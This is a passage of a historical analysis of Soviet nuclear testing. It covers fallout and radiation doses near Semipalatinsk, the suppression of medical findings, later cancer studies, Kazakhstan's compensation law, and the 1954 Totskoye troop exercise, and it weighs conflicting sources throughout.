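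Sakharov thought that more experienced scientists would have postponed the test because of the warm layer. On his account, the deaths came from a mistake about physics as well as a willingness to take risks. The organisers had just delayed the test by two days because clouds could have interfered with their cameras and aim, but they did not delay it again for air conditions that would have made the blast safer for the villages.

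Sakharov did not consider himself personally responsible, but wrote that he "could not escape a feeling of complicity". At dinner that night he proposed a toast, hoping that Soviet bombs would always explode over test sites and never over cities. A senior officer answered with a lewd joke about an old man who prays for strength while his wife offers to do the guiding. Sakharov took the joke to mean that scientists should make weapons and leave their use to the party and the army.

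Sakharov wrote his memoirs decades later, after he had turned against the Soviet leadership. Edward Geist, commenting on Wellerstein's article, judged from published Soviet documents that the memoirs are not always reliable. But the official record supports Sakharov's account of the two deaths.

### Fallout on Ust-Kamenogorsk

On 24 August 1956 a bomb exploded 100 metres above the Polygon, and rain brought some of its fallout down on Ust-Kamenogorsk, an industrial city about 340 kilometres to the east. Stepanov's group gave the yield as 26.5 kilotons. Logachev and colleagues gave it as 2.7 kilotons, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, since the cloud rose higher than the one from the 22-kiloton bomb of 1949.

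Makhijani quotes a Norwegian report that the fallout caused acute radiation poisoning and that the authorities took 638 people to hospital. Logachev and colleagues contradict this, writing that a team from Moscow began examining residents on 5 September, 12 days after the test, and found no symptoms of radiation sickness in them or in local hospital records.

The measured doses support the Russian account. The total outdoor dose in the city was about 10 R, a tenth of the usual threshold for radiation sickness. Makhijani puts the threshold lower, at about 30 rad, but even that is three times the measured dose. The team also arrived early enough to have seen any hair loss or bleeding, which take some weeks to develop. However, the examiners worked for a ministry that helped run the tests. Fallout that comes down with rain is also patchy, so some people may have received much more than 10 R.

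The date is also a problem, because the Norwegian report places the incident on 16 March 1956, five months before the August test. On 26 March, ten days after the supposed accident, the Soviet health ministry ordered the opening of two clinics, one of them in Ust-Kamenogorsk, whose work was at first secret. The timing and location make an earlier incident conceivable, but they may be a coincidence. The figure of 638 may also refer to people whom doctors were observing. Until somebody produces the hospital records, 638 should not count as an established number of radiation casualties.

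### Limits and exceptions

Until 1957 the Soviet Union, like the AEC, had the same radiation limit for the public as for the people who worked on the bomb. The limit fell from 60 R a year in 1946 to 30 in 1948 and 15 in 1953. The table compares this limit with the external doses in the places most affected by the tests. The figures from Logachev and colleagues for Sarzhal and Karaul count doses only from when the residents returned.

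| Place and year of test | Dose in Logachev and colleagues | Dose in Lindholm and colleagues | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolon, 1949 | 130 to 150 rad | 150 rad | 30 R |
| Kainar, 1951 | 7 rad | 11 rad | 30 R |
| Sarzhal, 1953 | 42 rad | 30 rad | 15 R |
| Karaul, 1953 | 13 rad | 23 rad | 15 R |
| Ust-Kamenogorsk, 1956 | 7.5 rad | 9.3 rad | 15 R |

Dolon received four or five times the limit, and Sarzhal exceeded it even after the evacuation. The limits were also too high to offer much protection. A person who received the permitted 30 R every year would have reached the average Dolon resident's dose within about five years.

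In 1957 Soviet scientists began setting separate radiation limits for the public and for nuclear workers. By 1960, when the Soviet Union was not testing, the public limit was 0.05 rem a year. When testing resumed in 1961, the limit for people near the Polygon became 2 R a year, forty times as high. This is one of the clearer signs in the Soviet record that officials tolerated more harm when they wanted to test, although 2 R was still much stricter than the limits of the early 1950s.

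The organisers also adopted several sensible rules for the 1961 and 1962 tests. They were not to fire in still air or when rain was falling within 100 kilometres, and the clouds from two successive tests were not to take the same path. A bomb exploded on the ground could yield no more than 0.5 kilotons, except for one 2-kiloton bomb each year, in the best weather. Officials thought these rules made the tests so safe that they stopped telling nearby residents when a test would take place.

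On 7 August 1962 a bomb of about 10 kilotons exploded at ground level, five times the highest yield the rules allowed. The doses were small this time, less than 1 rad in the most exposed settlement. Logachev and colleagues admit that organisers did not always meet safety requirements during the tests, and remark that "enough arguments can always be found, especially if the political reasons are attractive". The admission is striking because their report otherwise blames the villagers' poor health largely on bad food, bad water and a lack of doctors.

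### Why the numbers of exposed people differ

Many accounts state that the Soviet tests exposed 1.5 million people. Other counts are as low as a few thousand, but most of these figures measure different things.

| Number of people | Whom it covers | Dose | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 million | Everyone living in the vicinity | Not given | Lindholm and colleagues |
| 500,000 to 1 million | Everyone within 160 kilometres | Not given | Makhijani |
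| 220,000 | Residents with lower doses | 0.7 to 35 rem | Kassenova |
| 37,200 | Residents with higher doses | 35 to 99 rem | Kassenova |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | Balmukhanov's heavily exposed group | 160 rem on average | Makhijani |
| Almost 6,300 | Five villages, official commission of 1989 | 40 rem on average | Makhijani |

The largest figure for people exposed includes anyone who lived where some fallout landed. It counts a resident of the city of Semipalatinsk, who received about 0.04 rad from the August 1962 test, equivalent to four chest x-rays, the same way as a child in Dolon. Bowdoin College cites research attributing more than 95% of the local population's total dose to four tests, in 1949, 1951, 1953 and 1956. People living along a few narrow fallout tracks received most of that dose.

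The estimated number of deaths depends much more on the size of the heavily exposed group than on the total number of people exposed. The commission's 6,300 villagers received a combined dose of about 250,000 person-rem, which implies about 200 extra cancer deaths at the Advisory Committee's rate. Makhijani uses a somewhat lower rate and estimates almost 150. He assigns the whole dose to the first test, although two of the villages, Sarzhal and Kainar, received most of their fallout from later tests.

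Balmukhanov's figures add up to about 6.6 million person-rem, or about 5,300 deaths. Adding another million people with a tenth of a rem each would raise either estimate by only 80 deaths. The main disagreement is over whether 30,000 people or more received an average of 160 rem. That average is higher than Stepanov's group estimated for Dolon, the best-known of the contaminated villages, so Balmukhanov's total is probably much too high. The commission's total is probably too low for the whole region, because it covers only five villages.

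### Sakharov's estimate of deaths per megaton

Sakharov used the same reasoning about small doses to estimate worldwide harm. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (Sakharov, 1958), he concluded that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would harm about 10,000 people through cancer, inherited disorders and other diseases.

His argument concerned carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that is made when neutrons from a nuclear explosion hit nitrogen in the air. Plants absorb it, people eat it, and it remains radioactive for thousands of years. Even a "clean" hydrogen bomb, which produces little ordinary fallout, releases neutrons and so makes carbon-14.

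The English version, Sakharov (1990), gives a dose of 0.00075 R per megaton, spread over the whole time that the carbon remains radioactive. He assumed that the world's population in that period would be 30 billion, and that 1 R to the reproductive organs would cause inherited disease in one case out of 10,000:

30,000,000,000 × 0.00075 R × 1 case per 10,000 R = 2,250 cases of inherited disease per megaton.

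Cancer and other effects made up the rest of his total. Studies of exposed populations have not found the inherited diseases he expected. But doctors now think radiation is more likely to cause fatal cancer than he could have known, and at the Advisory Committee's rate the same dose would cause about 18,000 cancer deaths per megaton. His total therefore holds up despite the error about heredity, provided that there is no threshold below which radiation does no harm. That is a large assumption here, because each person's lifetime dose is thousands of times smaller than the dose from a chest x-ray.

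The atmospheric tests at the Polygon totalled about 6.6 megatons. By Sakharov's figure, they would harm some 66,000 people around the world over thousands of years. The first bomb, at 22 kilotons, would account for only about 220 of them, but it gave Dolon the highest dose of any village in the table above.

Most of the victims in Sakharov's calculation would be foreigners, and most were not yet born, so a government could give full weight to its own citizens and still ignore nearly all of the harm. Sakharov took that harm into account, and in the early 1960s he pressed Soviet leaders to accept the Partial Test Ban Treaty. He later claimed that it had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, and possibly millions, according to *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* by the American Institute of Physics. At 10,000 people per megaton, the treaty would have saved a million lives by preventing 100 megatons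 of atmospheric tests, less than twice the yield of the 58-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded in 1961.

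## Medical secrecy at Semipalatinsk and the admissions after 1989

While Sakharov was calculating the worldwide harm from each megaton, a small group of Kazakh doctors was examining the people who lived next to the Polygon. Saim Balmukhanov, chief radiologist of Kazakhstan's health ministry, led the group. His account in *The Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site* (Balmukhanov, 2014) first appeared in Russian in 1990. He wrote it some thirty years after the events and was angry about them, so his figures need checking against later work.

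### The expeditions

In 1952 and 1953 Balmukhanov often travelled to Semipalatinsk, but the authorities did not let him leave the city. A hospital doctor there described unusual illnesses in certain villages, which reminded him of reports from Hiroshima. He and his colleagues then spent a year driving around the region with radiation meters. In 1955 he saw shepherds in Dolon and Sarzhal who had lost some of their hair and had large sores on their arms.

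The members of the first medical expedition were mostly volunteers from Alma-Ata, then the Kazakh capital, who gave up their holidays. After two summers they reported to the regional Communist Party. A representative of the test site read out a prepared statement that blamed everything on vitamin deficiency, tuberculosis and brucellosis, an infection people catch from livestock. The doctors could not answer him because they had no figures on any of these.

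The researchers returned with specialists and a mobile laboratory from Kazakhstan's Academy of Sciences, and the Soviet health ministry's Institute of Biophysics joined the work in 1958 and 1959. Together they examined more than 8,000 people in three districts near the site and in two control districts where diet and infections were similar.

| Finding | Villages near the site, compared with control villages |
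|---|---|
| Darkened, thickened skin on exposed parts of the body | 10 to 20 times as common in Kainar, 5 to 10 times in Dolon and Sarzhal |
| Weakness and low blood pressure | 5 to 6 times as common |
| Hair loss and damaged nails | 2 to 3 times as common |
| Poor blood clotting | 90% of people, against 10% |

A Moscow dermatologist named the skin changes after pellagra, a vitamin-deficiency disease, because they looked like it. The test site's dietary explanation therefore had some basis. The best evidence against it came from Dolon, where the changes were two to five times as common among permanent residents as among people who had arrived after 1951. Both groups presumably ate much the same food. But the permanent residents may have been older, and the doctors who examined people knew which villages were contaminated.

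### The secret of Kainar

The skin changes were most common in Kainar, where the official dose was 7 rad, about a twentieth of the dose at Dolon. If radiation was the cause, they should have been more common in Dolon. Andrei Lebedinsky, director of the Institute of Biophysics, called the puzzle "the secret of Kainar".

Balmukhanov thought the official dose was wrong. Sergei Turapin, who had run the test site's radiation surveys, later told him that it might be, because fast aircraft had measured the fallout from 300 to 500 metres up, with filters that let the finest dust through. In 1989 Turapin raised his figure for Kainar to 41.5 rad. Balmukhanov multiplied this by four, because Turapin had assumed that the villagers were away for the first 20 days, but nobody had evacuated them. The decay formula used for St George suggests a factor of only 2 to 2.5, or about 100 rad at most. Even 100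 rad is far above other researchers' estimates.

Balmukhanov was right that the surveys missed what people ate and drank. *Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout* reconstructs doses for 3,183 people, most of them under 21 at the time of the fallout. The average thyroid dose was 43 rad, most of it from local food. Doses were highest after the September 1951 test, which contaminated Kainar, and averaged 110 rad. But a thyroid dose does not darken the skin, and under the rules of the time 110 rad to the thyroid counts as only 5 or 6 rem to the whole body.

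Cancer deaths in Kainar are just as hard to explain. Balmukhanov counted 214 in about 25 years, 2.5 times the rate for Kazakhstan and nearly 130 more than expected. For 1,900 people who received 11 rad, the Advisory Committee's rate gives about 17 extra cancer deaths over their lifetimes. Either the doses were many times higher than most researchers think, or something besides fallout caused many of the extra deaths.

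### The report of 1960

In the autumn of 1960 the doctors met test site staff to agree on a joint report. The staff first denied that anyone had received a high dose. They then put the dose at Sarzhal below 20 rad. When the doctors objected, Turapin produced another map with a higher figure. Balmukhanov and his colleague B. A. Atchabarov refused to sign.

That night Avetik Burnazyan, the deputy health minister in Moscow, threatened Balmukhanov by telephone and then tried to persuade him. Two men came to the doctors' room and talked about life in Siberian labour camps. They hinted that the doctors were undermining the country's defences and "helping imperialism". In the morning the two doctors signed, on the understanding that the report would include their disagreement. When Balmukhanov looked at the report again in 1989, the page recording their disagreement was missing.

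If Balmukhanov's account is accurate, officials used the rivalry with the West as a reason to suppress evidence of harm. Both states had paused their tests, so the officials were not trying to keep one on schedule. An honest report could have led to treatment or cleaner food for the villagers without delaying any bomb, though it might have made it harder to decide to resume testing.

The KGB had pressured Balmukhanov before. After the BBC reported that an expedition had found signs of radiation sickness, a KGB officer told him not to leave Moscow without informing someone. Lebedinsky warned him privately that he could lose his life as well as his career. According to the introduction to Balmukhanov's account, the authorities dismissed him and his team in 1959 and banned him from Semipalatinsk. This date is probably too early, since he describes the quarrel of 1960 and says that test site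 staff showed him secret papers in 1961.

He was surprised to learn from those papers that the organisers had postponed tests day after day when the wind might carry the cloud towards Kurchatov, the closed town where their staff lived. Avoiding one town is easier than avoiding every village on the steppe, but the delays show that the organisers would wait for the wind when their own families were in danger.

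Balmukhanov also accused the military of experimenting on villagers. When the army evacuated Karaul before the 1953 hydrogen bomb test, it left about 60 people behind. After the test, staff measured the radioactivity on their skin and clothes and took blood samples several times. Elsewhere he writes that the army left people there to guard homes and livestock, so the medical checks may have been an afterthought. Either way, the army knowingly left people in a place it considered too dangerous for their neighbours, and it kept the medical results secret.

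### A clinic with a false name

The state continued to study the villagers through a clinic in Semipalatinsk, Dispensary No. 4, which it disguised as an "anti-brucellosis" clinic. The name was believable because brucellosis was common among the herders. Balmukhanov dates the clinic to 1963, but the health ministry had ordered two clinics in the region in 1956, so the work may have begun earlier. The dispensary observed about 10,000 people for a quarter of a century. People in Dolon, Sarzhal, Karaul and Kainar learned their approximate doses only around 1990.

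They could have used that information much earlier. In 1958 the Kazakh expedition found that dairy products from a farm at Sarzhal contained seventy times the Soviet average of strontium-90. Strontium-90 collects in bone and takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, so eating less of the contaminated food would have reduced people's doses for decades. Supplying herders with other milk and meat would have cost much more than warning them, but without a warning they had no reason to ask for replacements.

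By 1990 only 3,000 of the 10,000 were left, according to the dispensary's chief doctor, Boris Gusev. Balmukhanov took this as a sign of how many people radiation had killed, but the drop is weak evidence without a comparison group, because many adults die or move away in 25 years. Gusev also thought the dispensary had counted at most 30% of the people exposed.

The volumes that the Kazakh doctors sent to the health ministry are no longer available, and Balmukhanov lists Turapin's dissertation among the documents that vanished or were destroyed. But Balmukhanov and Gusev kept enough data to publish after the Soviet Union collapsed.

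### Later studies of cancer deaths

The most important later study follows a group of villagers that researchers set up in the 1960s, and Gusev was one of its authors. Bauer, Gusev and colleagues (2005), in *Radiation Exposure due to Local Fallout from Soviet Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Testing*, traced deaths from 1960 to 1999 among 19,545 people from exposed and comparison villages. The estimated doses ranged from 2 to about 400 rem, and deaths from solid cancers (all except those of the blood) rose with dose. The result can be written as

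cancer death rate = ordinary rate × (1 + 1.77 × dose in sieverts).

A person who received 1 Sv (100 rem) would therefore have 2.77 times the ordinary risk, compared with about 1.3 times at the Advisory Committee's rate. *Is cancer risk of radiation workers larger than expected?* also describes the risk per unit of dose as considerably higher near Semipalatinsk than among the Japanese bomb survivors.

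The comparison villages may explain part of the difference. Suppose the death rate is 100 in the comparison villages, where doses were tiny, and 150 at every dose in the exposed villages. A line fitted to everybody will slope upwards, even though more radiation made no difference among the exposed. *Mortality from Cardiovascular Diseases in the Semipalatinsk Historical Cohort, 1960–1999* (Grosche, Lackland and colleagues, 2011) found this pattern for heart disease and stroke in the same group. The trend with dose was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the different starting rates. Cancer may behave differently, since radiation is known to cause it, but the exposed villages could also have had more cancer for other reasons.

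The doses are uncertain too. Grosche, Zhunussova and colleagues (2015), in *Studies of Health Effects from Nuclear Testing near the Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site*, report that the dose system used in the 2005 study tended to overestimate doses. A newer American and Russian method gives an average external dose of about 9 rad, with a maximum of 63 rad. They conclude that researchers need to redo the cancer analysis.

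If the doses were lower, radiation could explain all the extra deaths only if each rem was even more deadly. At the Advisory Committee's rate, 9 rad would raise cancer deaths by only about 3%, so lower doses make it more likely that much of the excess had other causes.

### The study of 2026

The newest cancer study, *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in Populations* (Dyussupov, Kissina and colleagues, 2026), uses a state medical register that Kazakhstan set up in 2002. The register holds records on more than 370,000 people, including children and grandchildren of those exposed. The study compared cancer deaths in six contaminated villages with those in Kokpekty, a district with much lower doses. The table gives deaths per 100,000 people a year, adjusted for age.

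| Period | Contaminated villages | Kokpekty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1954 | 186.5 | 36.9 | 5.05 |
| 1965–1969 | 440.5 | 71.7 | 6.14 |
| 1985–1989 | 263.5 | 113.3 | 2.33 |
| 2005–2009 | 349.9 | 272.6 | 1.28 |
| Since 2020 | 337.5 | 152.5 | 2.21 |

The villages had higher cancer mortality than Kokpekty in every period, but the early ratios are probably far too high because many early cancer deaths in Kokpekty were never recorded. In the first row, the villages already had five times Kokpekty's rate in the years when the heaviest fallout came down, too early for most radiation cancers to have appeared. Kokpekty's rate then rose more than sevenfold by 2005–2009.

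The study's official doses also look too high. The median for the district containing Karaul, Sarzhal and Kainar is 89 rem, but earlier researchers estimated external doses of 7 to 42 rad in those villages. The paper is inconsistent about whether its figures include radiation from food.

Dyussupov and colleagues also found that cancer made up a larger share of deaths among people with higher doses, even after they adjusted for age, sex and period of birth. Breast cancer, however, made up a smaller share of deaths at higher doses. They do not claim that radiation protects against breast cancer, which it is known to cause, and the result suggests that their method is also picking up differences in diagnosis or record-keeping.

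Better dose estimates would let researchers compare people within the exposed villages and rely less on comparisons with places like Kokpekty. *Semipalatinsk Legacy 35 Years On* (Kemelova, 2026) describes a new study in which Vladimir Drozdovitch of the US National Cancer Institute and an international team estimated external doses for 14,789 people from 15 settlements. Researchers reconstruct such doses from old radiation readings, measurements of soil, bricks and tooth enamel, and records of where each person lived.

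### Thyroids and children

The evidence is stronger for the thyroid. Charles Land and his colleagues used ultrasound to examine 2,994 residents of eight villages. According to Grosche and colleagues' 2015 review, thyroid lumps became more common as dose increased, at a rate consistent with studies of medical x-rays and bomb survivors. That agreement makes radiation a convincing explanation. But a single survey misses people who have died or moved away, and most thyroid lumps are not cancer.

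The evidence about later generations is much weaker. Balmukhanov reported psychiatric illness, mostly intellectual disability, in 1.3% of people in villages within 120 kilometres of the site and 0.8% of those somewhat farther away. He attributed the difference to inherited damage, but distance is a poor measure of dose, and he did not rule out poverty or differences in diagnosis. Grosche and colleagues report 107 boys for every 100 girls among 11,464 babies of exposed mothers, which is almost the normal ratio. A near-normal sex ratio does not rule out other effects, and in 2015 they knew of no newer studies of birth defects or intellectual disability.

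### Protest and closure

In 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded the Nevada–Semipalatinsk movement, which demanded an end to the tests. Balmukhanov became one of its leaders. In *The Willpower That Shackled the Monster*, an anniversary article by the Kazakh news agency Kazinform, the movement's vice-president says more than two million people in Kazakhstan joined.

Officials changed their position slowly. In May 1989 V. A. Bukatov, who chaired a government commission, wrote in a newspaper that illness in the region had no link with "the existing radiation situation". Even if that was true of radiation levels in 1989, it left open whether radiation in the 1950s had caused illness. According to Balmukhanov, a commission under the medical scientist A. F. Tsyb then confirmed the high rates of illness that the Kazakh doctors had found.

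The test site also released doses for about 10,000 people:

| Share of the 10,000 | Dose |
|---|---|
| 37% | 0.5 to 2 rem |
| 19% | 2 to 20 rem |
| 35% | 20 to 27 rem |
| 9% | 160 rem |

Without the lowest-dose group, 6,300 people remain, with an average dose of about 39 rem. The official commission of 1989 reported almost the same figures, nearly 6,300 people with an average of 40 rem. The commission therefore probably took its figures from the test site, so the match does not confirm that the doses were right.

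In July 1990 a newspaper reported a 7% excess of cancer near the site. Balmukhanov ridiculed the figure as theory, but it follows from the published doses. Applying the Advisory Committee's rate to those doses gives an excess of about 8%. Soviet parliamentary deputies who visited in January 1990 had noted a 35% excess among the dispensary's patients.

Moscow's first help was modest. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov ordered a new hospital, a research institute and extra food, including sugar, tea, tinned fruit and children's food. Balmukhanov saw the order as an indirect admission of harm, but complained that it offered no compensation for lost land.

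The last explosion at the Polygon took place on 19 October 1989. Kazakhstan's president closed the site by decree on 29 August 1991, 42 years to the day after the first test, when the republic was still part of the Soviet Union.

### What victims receive now

In 1992 independent Kazakhstan passed a law to compensate the people affected. It provides a one-time payment for each year that someone lived in one of five zones between 1949 and 1990. Kazinform's *What Benefits Are Due to People Born on the Territory of the Semipalatinsk Test Site* lists the current rates as multiples of an official index, now 4,325 tenge. The last column gives the total for someone who lived in a zone for the whole period.

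| Zone | Index units a year, 1949–1965 | Index units a year, 1966–1990 | Total in tenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk, including Dolon and Sarzhal | 5.23 | 1.05 | 498,000 |
| Maximum risk | 2.62 | 1.05 | 306,000 |
| Increased risk | 1.57 | 0.79 | 201,000 |
| Minimum risk | 1.05 | 0.52 | 133,000 |
| Preferential status | 0.26 | 0.26 | 47,000 |

Kazakhstan pays a person at most roughly $1,000 in total, about a hundredth of what an American downwinder with a listed cancer receives. But Kazakhstan is poorer, and it pays people whether or not they fall ill.

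Compensation is based on years of residence, which poorly reflects the radiation dose people received. Someone who was in Dolon when the fallout cloud arrived in August 1949 and left at the end of 1950 received most of the village's dose but qualifies for about 45,000 tenge, while someone who lived there from 1951 to 1990 missed that cloud and qualifies for about 450,000.

Other benefits include extra paid leave, wage supplements and priority in state hospitals. People disabled by radiation can spend two weeks a year in a sanatorium for free. The law also lets men retire at 50 and women at 45 if they lived in the two worst zones for at least five years between August 1949 and July 1963. Anyone who meets that condition is now at least 68, so early retirement no longer helps new applicants.

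Most of these benefits require a certificate, and many people cannot find documents to prove where they lived or worked. Kazinform's *A Single Register of Nuclear Test Victims Proposed in Kazakhstan* describes a 2026 meeting at which Senator Bibigul Zheksenbay said the state does not know how many victims there are. Participants proposed one national register, even though the medical register already covers 370,000 people. Kazakhstan's Constitutional Court has also advised the government to revise parts of its support in line with current science.

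Kazakhstan pays for these benefits, although Soviet leaders in Moscow made the decisions to test. Russia, the Soviet Union's legal successor, has had its own law since 2002 for Russian citizens exposed to the Semipalatinsk tests. To qualify, a person must have an estimated dose above 5 rem, so eligibility depends more closely on individual exposure than it does under Kazakhstan's zones. Kazakhstan is now seeking an international trust fund for victims through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty makes members that have tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the countries they harmed, but Russia has not joined it.

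## The Totskoye exercise of 1954

The Soviet army held a nuclear exercise in Russia itself on 14 September 1954, thirteen months after the hydrogen bomb test for which the authorities evacuated Sarzhal. A bomber dropped an atomic bomb on a training range near Totskoye, in what is now the Orenburg region, and troops then fought a mock battle on the ground around the explosion. The government kept the soldiers' part in it secret for 35 years.

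Sources differ on the basic figures. Physics Today's *Totskoye nuclear exercise* (2015) gives 40,000 troops, and The Independent's *Atom test used 45,000 people* (1993) gives 45,000. Most accounts put the yield at 40 kilotons. Physics Today identifies the bomb as an RDS-4, but that design yielded 28 kilotons when tested a year earlier, so either the reported yield or the bomb type may be wrong. The planned burst height was 350 metres, though a Soviet newspaper later gave 500.

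### Why the army wanted a live bomb

Much as in Nevada, commanders wanted to know whether troops could break through a defended line after an atomic strike and keep fighting on contaminated ground. According to Carter's *Soviet Troops Trained to Fight Underneath Nuclear Explosions*, they chose the area because its wooded hills resembled Western Europe.

In 1989, the Soviet armed forces' newspaper, Red Star, attributed the exercise to the Cold War and the growth of NATO, which in 1954 was preparing to admit West Germany. Deseret News' *'54 A-bomb tested near Soviet troops* quotes the newspaper as saying that "it never occurred to us to question any measure" that might strengthen the army. This is unusually direct testimony that rivalry stopped people from asking about harm, but blaming the Cold War was also a convenient excuse in 1989.

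Soviet commanders could easily have learned about the American Desert Rock exercises from the press. American television showed a Nevada shot live in April 1952, and reporters watched it from bleachers. The three Soviet planning papers that historians have translated do not mention Desert Rock, but many pages of one are missing, so it is unclear how much the Soviet army copied the Americans.

Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet commander of the Second World War, was in charge of the exercise. He reported to Nikolai Bulganin, the defence minister, and studied the safety questions at the site himself. The government and the Communist Party's Central Committee had also ordered special safety measures, so the country's top leaders shared responsibility for the exercise.

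### The safety plan

In August, Zhukov (1954) asked Bulganin in *Letter, G. Zhukov to the Marshal of the Soviet Union* to hold the exercise between 10 and 15 September because of the weather. He expected rain later in the month, along with north and north-east winds that would carry the cloud towards a railway and three towns. He wrote that dropping the bomb safely in such weather would be "absolutely impossible". The first Soviet bomb had exploded in the rain five years earlier, with the wind blowing towards Dolon.

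A report by Petrov (1954), in *On Safety [during the Totskoye Nuclear Exercise]*, sets out the rest of the plan. The bomber could drop its bomb only if the crew could see the target, no thunderclouds were near and the wind at 12 kilometres was blowing in a northerly direction. Residents had to follow different rules depending on how far away they lived:

| Distance from the target | What residents had to do | When |
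|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 km | Leave, with belongings and livestock | Five days before |
| 8 to 12 km | Go to natural shelters or dugouts | Three hours before |
| 12 to 15 km | Stand 15 to 20 metres away from buildings | One hour before |
| 15 to 50 km | Stay at home and not travel | On the day |

People under the bomber's path would also have to leave for a few hours, presumably in case the crew released the bomb early. Shields Warren had worried about the same kind of error in Nevada. The order to stand clear of buildings addressed the risk of collapse. The following year, a roof fell in and killed a child near the Polygon.

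The attacking troops would wait in trenches and shelters 5 to 8 kilometres from the target, inside the zone that civilians had to leave. Anyone without a shelter had to be at least 8 kilometres away. After the explosion, survey parties would measure the radiation and mark any ground above 25 R an hour with yellow and red flags, and the troops would go round it. Nobody was to receive more than 10 R in total.

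A man on ground just below the limit of 25 R an hour would reach the 10 R limit in about 24 minutes, so his officers would have to know how long he had been there. Petrov describes surveys of the ground and washing stations for the men, but there is nothing in the surviving pages about measuring each soldier's dose.

Ten days before the explosion, Zhukov and his officers reviewed the preparations. The notes of the *Meeting held by Marshal of the Soviet Union Com. G.K. Zhukov* (1954) show that he now wanted the nearest villages emptied three days beforehand instead of five. His August letter had put their population at 2,000, but the officers now counted 1,633 families, which would normally mean several times as many people. Soldiers were to receive a safety leaflet three days before the explosion, and civilians two days before.

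The officers had issued 15,000 pieces of dark film to protect soldiers' eyes from the flash and planned to issue another 20,000. They thought these 35,000 would be enough, although more than 40,000 men were taking part. The leadership and invited guests had 352 pairs of special glasses and a team under a colonel to track their radiation doses. The notes mention no such team for the troops. Organisers at the Polygon also postponed tests to protect their own town. Both cases suggest that organisers took the most care over the people closest to them.

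### The day of the exercise

A Tu-4 bomber dropped the bomb in the morning. Physics Today reports that other aircraft began bombing the range five minutes after the blast, and troops with 600 tanks and 600 armoured carriers drove over ground zero three hours later. The Independent describes a secret military film of soldiers fighting a mock battle after an hour. Yuri Sorokin, an intelligence officer, remembered marching through ground zero after six hours. Different units may have crossed at different times.

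Some participants denied that the troops had gone so close. Sergei Zelentsov, an officer who walked up to ground zero after the main columns had passed, wrote that the troops had stayed outside the heavily contaminated area. He recalled a crust of melted sand that broke underfoot like thin ice and had no footprints but his own.

Veterans' accounts also differ sharply from the plan for protective clothing. The Los Angeles Times article *1954 War Games Used Real Nuclear Bomb*, which draws on a 1992 investigation by the weekly Moscow News, reports that many soldiers never received gas masks and that some who did took them off because of the heat. In the newspaper's *Nuclear Blast Survivor Declares War on the Russian Army* (1993), Sorokin said the men could put masks on only if the radiation reached 5 R an hour. He said they breathed the dust for days and that their only decontamination was a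 swim in the Samara river four days later.

Accounts also conflict over what the men knew. Sorokin said officers took healthy men from their units and told them nothing about their mission, and Physics Today reports that the soldiers believed the bomb was a mock one. However, the safety leaflet was supposed to explain what to do when the atomic bomb fell, though some units may never have received it.

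Nobody has established whether anyone died that day. Red Star reported no injuries, but a few weeks later the newspaper Izvestia published an officer's claim that the explosion had killed and injured many servicemen, though he gave no number, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths, Injuries Told in '54 Urals A-Blast*. The nuclear bomb alone is unlikely to have killed many men in trenches 5 kilometres away, but the exercise also used live shells and bombs, which could have caused deaths unrelated to radiation.

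### How large the doses were

The height of the burst suggests that there was little fallout near the range. A standard rule puts the height below which an explosion causes heavy local fallout at about

height in metres = 55 × (yield in kilotons)^0.4.

For 40 kilotons this gives 240 metres. The rule can be off by about 30%, which could raise the limit to 312 metres, still below the planned height of 350 metres. However, neutrons from a bomb at that height make the soil directly below radioactive, and thousands of vehicles would have stirred up the dust.

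The few available radiation readings are fairly close, even though the men who reported them disagreed about the exercise. Zelentsov, who defended it, found no more than 1 roentgen an hour at the edge of ground zero. Sorokin, who was suing the army, said the level there was "about 1.5 roentgens". The article does not make clear whether he meant an hourly rate or a total dose. If it was an hourly rate, a man who crossed the area in ten minutes would have received about a quarter of a roentgen from the ground.

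Men who crossed earlier would have received more. By the decay formula used for St George, a dose rate of 1.5 R per hour six hours after the blast would have been about 13 R per hour one hour after it. Ten minutes at that rate would have given a man roughly 2 R, still well below the limit. These estimates exclude radioactive dust that the men swallowed or breathed in.

Suppose that all 44,000 soldiers in Sorokin's account received 1.5 R. At the Advisory Committee's rate,

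44,000 × 1.5 rem × 8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem ≈ 53 deaths.

If every man had received the full 10 R, there would be about 350 extra deaths. If a quarter of the men would die of cancer anyway, as in the United States, chance would move the number of cancer deaths by about 90 in either direction. A careful study could therefore probably have detected 350 extra deaths, but not 53. Nobody did one. Alexey Yablokov, President Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health, said in 1993 that nobody had followed the soldiers' health and that no documents about their exposures were available.

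The official case was no better documented. When reporters asked for the records, General V. Denisov of the Defence Ministry refused to provide them. He said the army must have protected its men because radiation levels had been low, the manoeuvres short and the instructions strict. He based this largely on the plan for the exercise, and he released no measurements to show whether officers had followed it.

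The veterans' illnesses are real, but it is hard to show that the bomb caused them. A week after the exercise, Sorokin went to hospital with violent headaches, and he was ill from then until the lawsuit. In 1991 a clinic in Kiev that treated Chernobyl patients found his illnesses "analogous" to those of workers who had cleaned up after that accident. But similar symptoms do not show how much radiation he received, and the dose he reported is far below the 100 rem or so that causes radiation sickness. Either he received much more than he thought, or most of his illnesses had other causes.

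Newspapers in the early 1990s reported that only about 1,000 of the 44,000 men were still alive. That cannot be a fair measure of the death toll, because a soldier who was 20 in 1954 would have been 59 in 1993, and most Soviet men who reached 20 lived longer than that. The figure probably includes only the survivors whom journalists or veterans' groups had found.

### The pledge of secrecy

Three days after the explosion, the Soviet news agency Tass reported a nuclear test but did not mention the troops. The soldiers had signed pledges not to talk about the exercise, according to VID's *How it was* (2000), a Russian television programme. A soldier who kept this pledge could not tell his doctor about the exercise, even though it might explain his illness. Doctors gave Sorokin 63 different diagnoses over the years, none of them radiation sickness.

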